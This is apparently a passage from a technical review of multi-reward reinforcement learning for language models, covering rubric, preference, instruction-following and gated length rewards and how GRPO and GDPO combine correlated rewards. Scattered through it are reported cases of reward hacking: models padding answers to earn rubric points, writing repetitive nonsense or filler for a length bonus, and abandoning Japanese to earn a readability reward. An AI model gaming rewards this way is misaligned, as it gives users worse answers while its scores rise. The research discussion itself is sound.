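*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Its main run trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, and the average response grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. On HealthBench, coverage, the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria concern whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

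To test whether verbosity had lowered appropriateness, another run used half the token limit. Responses were 42% shorter, at 6,800 characters, but appropriateness regained almost none of what it had lost in training. Its score was 27.1, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Coverage fell to 30.4, losing 1.7 of the 5.5 points it had gained in training.

The paper concludes that length does not cause the damage. That is fair for the range it tested, but even 6,800 characters is more than twice the original length, and the harm may come with the first few thousand extra characters. A strong penalty for departing from the untrained model reduced the length to 4,100 characters, and appropriateness recovered to 49.3. But coverage fell back to 28.4, so the penalty also undid most of the learning, and the effect of length can't be separated from the other effects of training.

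The paper reports a direct test of whether length raises the rubric reward, which edited the untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four domains and recorded how the reward changed. Adding correct, relevant material that the prompt hadn't requested raised the reward by 22.7 points out of 100 in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. In medicine, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic changed it by −0.4. Extra words alone did not raise the reward, so length looks like a by-product of covering more criteria.

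Length can correlate strongly with rubric reward even when it is only a by-product of including the required content, because content takes up tokens. Whether the extra length is required content or padding matters more when a developer pushes for brevity, because the model can cut only padding without losing rubric reward.

How the criteria are combined also affects the link. The paper tested a rule that groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. With the wording unchanged, naming a medical item lowered the reward by 0.3 points under this rule instead of raising it by 7.3. If a group has four criteria and a response meets each of the other three half the time, independently, meeting the fourth raises the reward only one time in eight. Meituan's rule, which sets the rubric reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion, should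 likewise reduce the gain from collecting easy points. The model trained with grouping still wrote long responses, averaging 10,400 characters, with appropriateness at 34.9.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem with rubric rewards to missing penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The second paper's results support both views. Under the ordinary sum, adding a single criterion that requires the response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the user raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. The paper's full method, which rewrites each group as one description and states what would make a response fail it, reached 36.8. Combining the method with the added criterion reached 43.1.

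Extra text also makes that added criterion harder to meet. The judge found it unmet in 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and in 81.7% after the paper inserted additional rubric terms. A rubric that gives such criteria enough weight could favour shorter responses.

Evidence from other models is consistent with this but doesn't settle the question. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. From the concise to the detailed versions, median length more than tripled and the benchmark score rose in both models. The paper notes that the instruction changed the content as well as the length.

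In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) compared six sets of answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, written by two models at three levels of reasoning effort each. Within a question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74, depending on the judge. Yet the two models had practically the same average scores, 0.868 and 0.875, although one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's. Lin's explanation is that more complete answers to a question are usually longer, but a wordier style does not raise the score. Rollouts in a training group all come from one model, so differences in their length may come more from completeness than from style, which would favour a positive correlation. But 24 questions with six answers each is a small sample.

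Rubric training doesn't always lengthen responses. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's average answer fell from 683 tokens to 364 after training with the paper's reusable health rubrics, and to 425 after training with rubrics written by people.

### Preference scores

The link between length and preference scores predates rubric training and starts with the data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and length is a major stylistic influence on votes in large public comparisons of chatbots. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. Work published in 2024 documented this, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists it as a known bias, with long responses often scoring highly regardless of how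 helpful they are. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts verbosity among the surface features that training amplifies because they are easier to produce than better answers.

Developers have since tried to train the length bias out, with partial success. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. It was 0.369 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.267 for a model of the same size from Skywork. A correction tested in the paper raised the first correlation to 0.441 instead of lowering it. These are overall correlations, so differences between prompts may account for part of them.

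A longer answer is sometimes better, so a positive correlation between length and reward is not all bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two earlier corrections, one that balanced lengths in the training data and one that gave length its own output in the reward model. Both weakened the link between reward and length but made the models worse at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where people favour the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. A preference score that ignored length completely would therefore be a poorer measure of what people want, and even a good reward model can be expected to conflict somewhat with a length reward.

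### Instructions that a program can check

The IFEval reward's relation to length depends on the instruction, most clearly when the instruction sets an explicit length constraint. Suppose a group has four rollouts of 300, 380, 450 and 520 words, and each earns 1 if it obeys the instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

| Instruction | Rollouts that pass | Correlation of passing with word count |
|---|---|---|
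| At least 400 words | 450, 520 | +0.89 |
| At most 400 words | 300, 380 | −0.89 |
| Between 350 and 460 words | 380, 450 | +0.03 |

A length reward conflicts with the first instruction and supports the second. With the third, it helps if the rollouts are too long and hurts if they are too short. This group has one rollout that is too long and one that is too short, so the correlation is close to zero even though whether a rollout passes depends only on its length.

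Format constraints vary more in how they relate to length. Requiring five bullet points or three titled sections comes close to setting a minimum length, so responses that pass should tend to be longer. If the whole output has to be JSON, adding a friendly sentence before the data makes the response longer and causes it to fail. A ban on commas works like an absence-based criterion, because each additional sentence is another chance to break it. Other format rules, such as putting the title in a particular kind of bracket, should be almost unrelated to length.

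Content constraints relate to length in the same way as rubric criteria. A longer response makes it easier to use a given keyword three times but harder to avoid a given word. When a prompt combines several instructions, their effects can cancel out or reinforce each other.

These signs are deductions from how the checks work. The size of the correlations in training depends on the mix of prompts and on how often the rollouts in a group differ. LongCat-Flash already followed 86.1% of the instructions on the IFEval benchmark before the training that Bai and colleagues describe. With a model that good, all rollouts will pass on many prompts, which leaves the correlation undefined on those prompts. Averaging over prompts can also hide strong correlations, because positive ones on prompts with a minimum length and negative ones on prompts with a maximum may average to roughly zero.

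### When two rewards check the same requirement

LongCat-Flash's training combines the IFEval reward with a rubric reward on instruction-following prompts, and Bai and colleagues note that the two can correlate. The simplest reason is that both may measure the same thing. For example, if a prompt asks for a summary in exactly three bullet points, a program counts the bullets for the IFEval reward, and the rubric may well include "uses exactly three bullet points" as a criterion. In that case, a response with four bullets loses points on both rewards for the same mistake.

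If the judge counts correctly and the shared criterion is independent of the others, the correlation between the two rewards is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the rubric reward due to the shared criterion}}{\text{total variance of the rubric reward}}}$$

If the rubric has five equally weighted criteria, each satisfied independently in half the rollouts, the one it shares with the IFEval reward accounts for a fifth of the rubric reward's variance, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.45. If the shared bullet-point criterion counts as essential under Meituan's rule, the correlation rises to 0.90, and the IFEval reward mostly repeats information already in the rubric reward. Judge errors would lower both correlations.

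Length can also correlate the two rewards when they share no requirement. If the instruction sets a minimum of 400 words and the rubric mostly checks whether items are present, longer rollouts tend to score better on both, so the correlation is positive. If the instruction instead sets a maximum of 150 words, a response that covers every rubric item may break the limit, which makes the correlation negative. This negative correlation reflects a real trade-off between two things the user wants, whereas a shared requirement counts the same judgement twice.

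Preference scores and rubric rewards also overlap, since a reward model and a judge with a checklist both tend to favour complete answers. Meituan's training increases this overlap by capping a response's preference score at its rubric reward when the rubric reward is below 0.5, so a response with a rubric reward of 0.3 and a preference score of 0.8 gets 0.3 for both. If a response fails an essential criterion, both are zero. On writing prompts, which also have a length reward, the rubric and preference rewards will therefore often favour the same rollouts, often the longer ones.

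## Length rewards that are paid only for correct answers

Meituan's cap on the preference score makes two rewards agree by rule, whatever the responses look like. Many developers apply a stricter rule to the length reward and pay it only when the answer is correct. This is a gated length reward. In the general form that Liu and colleagues give, a reward $r_k$ counts only if a more important reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

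$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

With the hard limit of 4,000 tokens, the gated reward is 1 if a response is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise. The table below shows this reward for the invented group of four rollouts from the first section, where the ungated length reward had a correlation of −0.58 with correctness.

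| Rollout | Tokens | Correctness | Gated length reward | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.22 | +2.00 |
| D | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −2.00 |

The only change in the length column is that rollout D, which is short and wrong, now gets 0 instead of 1. This moves the correlation to +0.33. The long correct answers no longer get a negative advantage, and the wrong answer gets the lowest advantage. This ordering holds for any positive weights because a wrong answer gets nothing from either reward.

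### Why developers gate the length reward

If wrong answers can get the length reward, a model can collect it by giving up early, which is easier than solving the problem. Giving the reward only for correct answers prevents this. It also stops length from determining the update on prompts where every rollout is wrong, because all the rollouts then get 0 on both rewards.

The same problem appears when developers want longer responses. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model that judged whether answers were right got a bonus for longer reasoning, whether or not its judgement was correct. It learned to write repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. Another version of this bonus led the model to write coherent filler and then guess. The final version gave the bonus only for correct judgements.

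Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested the effect of restricting a length reward to correct responses, using a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward depends on where a response's length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct responses to the same question. When only correct responses could receive it, the trained model averaged 63.3% accuracy and 2,710 tokens over five mathematics benchmarks. When incorrect responses could also receive it, the trained model averaged 60.2% and 4,658 tokens. The original model averaged 58.9% and 4,765 tokens.

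Oddly, responses were much longer when more of them were rewarded for brevity. Length was also sensitive to the reward weights. With the gate in place, raising the weight on correctness from 0.9 to 1.5 gave responses of 4,547 tokens, longer than the 3,974 from training with no length reward. Because length varied this much with the weights, the comparison is only modest evidence for the gate.

### How the gate correlates the two rewards

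Suppose that a share $p$ of the rollouts for a prompt is correct and that a share $q$ of the correct ones is within the limit. Write $c$ for the correctness reward and $g$ for the gated length reward. Since $g$ is never 1 unless $c$ is also 1, the mean of $g$ and the mean of the product $cg$ are both $pq$. The covariance is therefore

$$\text{Cov}(c,g) = pq - p \cdot pq = pq(1-p)$$

The variances are $p(1-p)$ and $pq(1-pq)$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

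$$\rho(c,g) = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}}$$

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive an equivalent formula for a format reward that requires a correct answer.

This correlation is never negative, and the length of the wrong answers doesn't enter into it. For the ungated reward $\ell$ it does. If a share $s$ of the wrong answers is within the limit, then

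$$\rho(c,\ell) = (q-s)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}, \qquad m = pq + (1-p)s$$

If a model solves a prompt half the time, and 60% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones are within the length limit, the ungated reward has a correlation of −0.35 with correctness and the gated reward has a correlation of +0.65. For a reasoning model whose wrong answers run long, the ungated correlation is already positive, and gating strengthens it. At the same solve rate, if 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones are within the limit, gating raises the correlation from +0.44 to +0.90. With a hard limit, gating never lowers the correlation.

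The next table gives the correlation for other values of $p$ and $q$.

| Correct answers within the limit ($q$) | 10% of rollouts correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The correlation tends to 1 as $q$ tends to 1, so the gated reward gets closer to the correctness reward as training brings a larger share of correct answers within the limit. Something similar happened in a mathematics run by Olaleye and colleagues, where a gated format reward was identical to the correctness reward by step 50.

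Squaring the correlation gives the share of the gated reward's variance that correctness accounts for. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, correctness accounts for 43% of the variance if 60% of the correct answers are within the length limit, and 82% if 90% are. In the second case, the remaining 18% comes from whether correct answers are within the limit.

A gate can also be part of what looks like a single reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for an early example, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025:

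$$R = c\,\bigl(1 - \alpha f(L)\bigr) = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\, c\,\bigl(1 - f(L)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the response gets longer relative to the correct responses for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side is the left-hand side rearranged as a weighted sum of a correctness reward and a gated length reward.

The formula also holds for rewards unrelated to length, as long as both rewards are binary and a response can earn one only if it also earns the other. In the code rewards that Hu and colleagues use, a program must have valid syntax to compile, must compile to run, and must run without errors to pass all its tests. A further reward, for running faster than a reference program, requires passing every test. If 90% of the programs for a prompt run without errors and 40% pass all tests, the correlation between those two rewards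 is 0.27. If only 50% run without errors and 40% pass all tests, it is 0.82.

### Mathematics with a 4,000-token limit

Liu and colleagues first trained without a gate. They trained DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps each on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Rollouts could run to 8,000 tokens, twice the limit for the length reward.

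The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Its correctness reward fell over the same period, then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall again, and the longest responses in each batch became much longer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model maximizes the easier reward first. Before training, this model exceeded the 4,000-token limit on 91.5% of its attempts at AIME problems. An ungated length reward pushes such attempts below the limit even on prompts where every rollout is wrong, which could shorten the model's reasoning on problems it might otherwise have solved. The early fall in correctness could therefore have happened even if the shorter rollouts within a group were not more often wrong.

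After training, nearly all answers met the length limit on most benchmarks, but accuracy fell on AIME, the hardest one. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and 54.6% with GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 55.4% to 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO. On the easier benchmarks, accuracy mostly held steady or rose.

An obvious remedy, giving length a smaller weight, raised the share of answers over the limit by only a few percentage points. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of AIME answers over the limit was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% with GRPO, and 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9% with GDPO. Cutting the weight to a quarter improved accuracy somewhat, especially with GRPO, where it rose from 50.2% to 53.3%.

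GRPO's normalization may explain part of this. *APR* (2026) points out that when every answer in a group is correct, only length varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of the length penalty. For example, if half the rollouts have a total reward of $1+w$ and the other half have 1, the advantages are the same for every positive $w$. The weight of an ungated length reward also cancels in this way when every answer is wrong. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing each reward, so the weight doesn't cancel in these groups, but GDPO's over-length rate also barely changed with the weight. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that staying under the limit is much easier than solving the problem, fits both methods.

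They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with equal weights. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the share of answers over 4,000 tokens, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, ungated | GDPO, ungated | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6 / 26.0 | 94.1 / 0.5 | 93.9 / 0.1 | 93.2 / 2.7 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
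| AIME | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| AMC | 82.9 / 57.2 | 83.8 / 0.6 | 84.0 / 0.3 | 82.9 / 8.6 | 85.9 / 3.8 |
| Minerva | 49.8 / 41.8 | 53.2 / 0.2 | 53.8 / 0.1 | 53.2 / 2.5 | 53.4 / 1.0 |
| Olympiad | 58.2 / 60.6 | 60.2 / 1.1 | 59.7 / 0.4 | 59.1 / 10.3 | 60.8 / 6.2 |

With the gate, correctness fell only slightly early in training. Gating raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's, but it also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GDPO's accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. GRPO's average accuracy did not change, although its answers also got longer.

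The 4.6-point gain on AIME is uncertain because it amounts to less than one and a half of the benchmark's 30 problems. Part of the gain may also come from the gated model's extra tokens, so the model is better described as trading some brevity for accuracy.

Lowering the length reward's weight had a clearer effect once the reward was paid only for correct answers. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, the over-length rate on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% with GRPO. With GDPO, it rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changed. GDPO's lead in average accuracy shrank from 2.1 points at equal weights (70.4% against 68.3%) to 0.6 points at a weight of 0.25 (71.2% against 70.6%), but it still had fewer over-length answers.

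### Code with a third reward

For code, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. A program received the length reward only if it passed every test, so one that passed nine out of ten received 0.9 for correctness and no length reward. In a second configuration, they added a bug reward, which was 1 if the program compiled and ran without errors.

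The table gives the average share of tests passed, the share of responses over the limit and the share of programs with errors, all in percent.

| Benchmark | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 / 5.2 / 25.0 | 68.3 / 5.0 / 23.5 | 68.1 / 11.2 / 20.3 | 67.8 / 8.5 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 / 14.2 / 14.1 | 65.8 / 14.3 / 13.2 | 65.6 / 19.3 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 15.8 / 2.5 |
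| Codeforces | 68.1 / 18.1 / 7.0 | 71.2 / 18.4 / 5.6 | 69.5 / 16.9 / 2.5 | 69.4 / 13.6 / 1.8 |
| Taco | 45.1 / 11.8 / 37.7 | 48.4 / 10.8 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 14.7 / 30.0 | 45.1 / 10.6 / 28.0 |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks and had similar over-length rates. Adding the third reward reduced errors under both methods, but GDPO's lead in tests passed nearly disappeared because GDPO passed fewer tests than before on every benchmark, while GRPO passed more on three of the four. GDPO's remaining advantages were shorter responses and fewer errors.

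These three rewards overlap. A program earns the length reward only if it passes every test, and a program that passes every test has run without errors, so it also earns the bug reward. The third reward therefore adds both a new objective and another correlated signal. Liu and colleagues did not train on code with an ungated length reward, so their experiment can't show how much the gate contributed.

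### Meituan's softer gates

Bai and colleagues at Meituan use a lower threshold. They leave the length reward unchanged if the main task reward is at least 0.5 and truncate it otherwise. The main task reward is correctness for mathematics and code, and the rubric reward for writing. For instruction-following prompts, they describe a similar rule based on the IFEval reward, although their list of rewards for those prompts doesn't include length.

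They call the length rule analogous to their cap on the preference score, which takes the smaller of the two rewards. If the length rule works the same way, it is a hard gate when correctness is either 0 or 1, because a wrong answer gets a length reward of 0. It is more gradual on writing prompts, where a short response with a rubric reward of 0.4 would get a length reward of 0.4 instead of 1. With a rubric reward of 0.5 it would get the full 1, so the length reward still jumps at the threshold.

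The gate can reverse the usual conflict between brevity and rubric rewards. Suppose four writing rollouts have rubric rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 and ungated length rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The correlation between the two rewards is −0.95, because the more complete responses are longer. The gate lowers the first two length rewards to 0.3 and 0.4, which changes the correlation to +0.85. If every rollout had a rubric reward of at least 0.5, the gate would change nothing and the conflict would remain.

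Meituan's soft length penalty also makes the gated reward a closer copy of correctness than a tight hard limit would. For a gated reward that can take any value, the correlation depends on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $v$ of the length reward among correct answers:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{v^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2}}}$$

The soft penalty gives nearly the same reward to all responses below or just above the reference length, so most correct answers may have similar length rewards. If half the rollouts are correct and their length rewards have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (all assumed figures), the correlation between length reward and correctness is 0.99. Bai and colleagues report no training run without the gates, so the gates' effect on LongCat-Flash is unknown.

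### What the gate gives up

A length reward that partly duplicates the correctness reward may be acceptable if correctness matters most to the developer, because it also favours correct answers and gives nothing for short wrong ones. But adding the two rewards counts correctness nearly twice, so a developer who raises the weight on the length reward to get shorter answers also strengthens the pressure to be correct.

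Gating also removes any reward for keeping wrong answers short. After gated training with GDPO, 42.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME answers were wrong, so the 12.3% that exceeded the length limit could all have been wrong. A wrong answer takes as much compute to generate as a correct answer of the same length.

Some correct answers still get a negative advantage. If eight of ten rollouts are correct and six of those are within the limit, the average total reward is 1.4, but the two long correct answers get only 1. *DRPO* (2025) works through examples for several published length rewards and finds misleading advantages with all of them. The worst, HAPO, gave advantages in the wrong direction in 6 of 10 cases.

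Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace a related problem to the group average. They consider a reward of $1-\gamma L$ for a correct answer of $L$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, with an average length of $\bar L$, a correct answer's advantage before any division by the standard deviation is

$$A = \left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar L\right)$$

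Let $n$ of the $G$ rollouts be correct, with average length $\bar L$. The length term compares a correct answer's length with $\frac{n}{G}\bar L$ instead of $\bar L$, because wrong answers count as zero in the group average. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, they average 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The comparison length is then 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is shorter than the average correct answer, yet the length term lowers its advantage from 0.75 to 0.55 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That division offsets some of the reduction, and would offset all of it if all correct answers had the same length.

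Their reward also shows that the sign of the correlation depends on how the developer writes the gate. Peng and colleagues subtract a penalty from correct answers, while Liu and colleagues add a bonus to them. For a hard limit, the two versions can produce exactly the same total:

$$c + c\,\ell = 2c - c\,(1-\ell)$$

A correctness reward of 1 plus a bonus of 1 for correct answers within the length limit gives the same total as a correctness reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1 for correct answers over the limit. If half the rollouts are correct and 60% of the correct ones are within the limit, the bonus has a correlation of +0.65 with correctness, while the penalty, counted as a negative reward, has a correlation of −0.50. GRPO computes the same advantages for both versions because it uses only the total reward. GDPO normalizes the two parts separately, so its advantages depend on which version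 the developer chose.

Peng and colleagues fix this by comparing lengths only among the correct answers. Each correct answer gets a length advantage relative to the other correct answers for the same prompt, scaled by the share of rollouts that are correct, and wrong answers get zero. The length advantages of the correct answers add up to zero, so within each group the length signal has no correlation with correctness, even though only correct answers receive it.

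On the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, this method averaged 68.5% accuracy and 4,908 tokens over four mathematics benchmarks. Training on correctness alone gave 68.1% and 6,061 tokens, and GRPO with a linear length penalty gave 64.6% and 4,747 tokens. On DeepScaleR, the method gave 72.2% and 3,095 tokens, correctness alone gave 72.5% and 4,182 tokens, and the linear penalty gave 68.3% and 2,981 tokens. The method also bounds the length signal and weakens it on hard problems, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from removing the correlation.

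## What correlation does to a sum of rewards

The training algorithm adds the length reward to the other rewards whether or not a developer gates it. GDPO corrects for differences in scale between rewards but not for correlation. The sum therefore counts twice whatever two positively correlated rewards have in common, and when two rewards are negatively correlated, gains on one cancel losses on the other.

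### The variance of a sum

Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for a rollout's deviations from the group mean on two rewards. Its total reward deviates from the mean total by $d_1 + d_2$, and the square of that is $d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2d_1d_2$. Averaging over the group gives the variance of the total, and the same steps work for any number of rewards:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_k \sum_l \text{Cov}(r_k, r_l) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} \rho_{kl}\,\sigma_k\sigma_l$$

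Hu and colleagues start from this identity because GRPO divides by the square root of this variance. In their four-rollout example from the first section, the reward with the widest range accounts for 14.17 of the total variance of 15.55, or 91%, so the near-perfect correlation between the other two hardly affects the total.

The identity describes the size of the sum. To see how much each reward contributes to it, write each deviation as $\sigma_k z_k$, where $z_k$ is the standardized reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. GRPO's advantage is then

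$$A = \frac{\sigma_1 z_1 + \dots + \sigma_n z_n}{\sigma_R}$$

The denominator is the same for every rollout in the group, so each reward's standard deviation acts as its weight. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 2 for a length penalty, GRPO gives length four times the weight of correctness. GDPO adds the $z_k$ directly, so all the weights are 1 unless the developer sets others.

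GRPO's weights also change from prompt to prompt. A 0-or-1 correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the rollouts are correct, 0.3 when 10% are and 0.14 when 2% are. Correctness therefore has less weight relative to length on a hard prompt, if the length reward varies as much there as it does on a prompt where half the rollouts are correct.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) standardizes each reward as GDPO does but has no batch step. The paper gives an example with three responses, and the first two columns of numbers below come from it.

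| Response | First reward | Second reward | GRPO advantage | Sum of standardized rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.26 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | +0.07 | +0.46 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | +1.19 | −0.16 |

The paper prints GRPO advantages of −1.38, 0.43 and 0.95, which don't follow from these rewards. GRPO ranks the responses by the first reward, and the second reward has almost no effect. Standardizing favours the second response, which does fairly well on both rewards. But the correlation between the two rewards is −0.94, so the standardized rewards mostly cancel and their sums are small.

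The same paper shows what unequal scale can do. In its experiment, models translated English into Japanese and received one reward for accuracy and another for readability, with readability scores varying more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered one prompt with an English paraphrase, which got a readability score of 0.99. When the rewards were standardized, the model still translated the text.

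### Double counting and cancellation

Once the rewards are standardized, every variance is 1 and every covariance is a correlation. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$,

$$\text{Var}(z_1 + z_2) = 2(1+\rho)$$

When two standardized rewards with correlation $\rho$ are added with equal weight, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the sum. Since this value is the same for both, correlation between the rewards changes how large the sum tends to be but can't make one reward more influential than the other.

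With three rewards, it can. Suppose a writing prompt has a rubric reward, a preference score and a length reward. The rubric reward and the preference score have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.4 with the length reward. (These figures are invented.) Ichihara and colleagues derive the correlation between reward $i$ and the sum of $K$ standardized rewards:

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{K + \sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq j} \rho_{jl}}}$$

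If the three rewards were uncorrelated, each would have a correlation of 0.58 with the sum. With the correlations above, that figure is 0.81 for both the rubric reward and the preference score, and 0.12 for the length reward. The developer weighted all three equally, but the length reward has almost no influence on the sum because the other two largely measure the same thing and are both negatively correlated with the length reward.

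Cancellation also affects individual rollouts. The table below shows this for the four invented rollouts from the first section, using the ungated length reward and standardized scores.

| Rollout | Correctness | Length reward | Sum | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long, correct) | +0.50 | −0.87 | −0.37 | 0.27 |
| B (long, correct) | +0.50 | −0.87 | −0.37 | 0.27 |
| C (short, correct) | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.37 | 1.00 |
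| D (short, wrong) | −1.50 | +0.87 | −0.63 | 0.27 |

The last column follows Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, a method from Alibaba. It is the size of the sum divided by what the size would be if all the terms had the same sign:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k\right|}$$

*GD²PO* treats the cancelled part as lost signal and leaves heavily conflicted rollouts out of the update. Its stricter version drops every rollout whose rewards have opposite signs. In this group that leaves only C, so the wrong answer no longer gets a negative advantage. Cancellation is sometimes correct, though, because a long correct answer is better on correctness and worse on length.

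How much conflict a group contains also depends on how one counts it. *GPDPO* (2026) tracks the share of rollouts with both positive and negative advantages, which is 75% here. It also tracks the share of untied pairs in which each rollout beats the other on some reward. That share is 40% here, because only A–D and B–D qualify out of five untied pairs. Both rates fell in its training runs. Rewards that no longer vary within a group could explain part of such a fall, because the first measure counts an advantage of zero as neither positive nor negative.

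Bai and colleagues use a single diagnostic for scale and correlation, the product of two terms. One is highest when all the standardized rewards have equal weight. With GRPO's weights of 0.5 and 2 it is 0.74, and with GDPO it is always 1. The other measures dependence, and for two rewards it is

$$\eta_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{1+|\rho|}$$

Because of the absolute value, correlations of +0.6 and −0.6 both give 0.63. That is reasonable for a measure of dependence, but it does not distinguish double counting, where the variance of the sum is 3.2, from cancellation, where it is 0.8.

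### Which prompts get larger updates

GRPO gives every group's advantages the same spread, so it scales totals down when positive correlation makes them vary more and up when negative correlation makes them vary less. If two standardized rewards have a correlation of −0.9, their sum has a variance of only 0.2, and GRPO would scale up the remaining differences by a factor of 2.2. Small differences between totals, including those caused by a judging model's errors, can therefore produce advantages as large as those from big differences.

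GDPO's batch step instead divides every group by the same number, so groups with a larger sum before the step still have larger advantages after it. The next table gives the standard deviation of the sum for different kinds of prompt in the same batch.

| Rewards on the prompt | Standard deviation of GDPO's sum |
|---|---|
| Only one reward varies | 1.00 |
| Two, correlation −0.35 | 1.14 |
| Two, uncorrelated | 1.41 |
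| Three, uncorrelated | 1.73 |
| Two, correlation +0.65 | 1.82 |

The correlations of −0.35 and +0.65 are those of the ungated and gated length rewards in the previous section's example, which used the same responses for both. If a developer gates the length reward on one task but not on another, the advantages on the gated task are about 1.6 times as large, a ratio the developer never chose. Other things being equal, a task with three rewards also gets larger updates than a task with two.

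Larger updates where rewards agree would make sense if the rewards were independent evidence of quality, which a gated length reward is not.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *DVAO* that if the weights add up to 1, the mean square of GRPO's advantages is at least as large as that of a weighted sum of standardized rewards, and that the two are equal only if every correlation between the rewards is 1. They argue that GRPO's larger advantages make training unstable.

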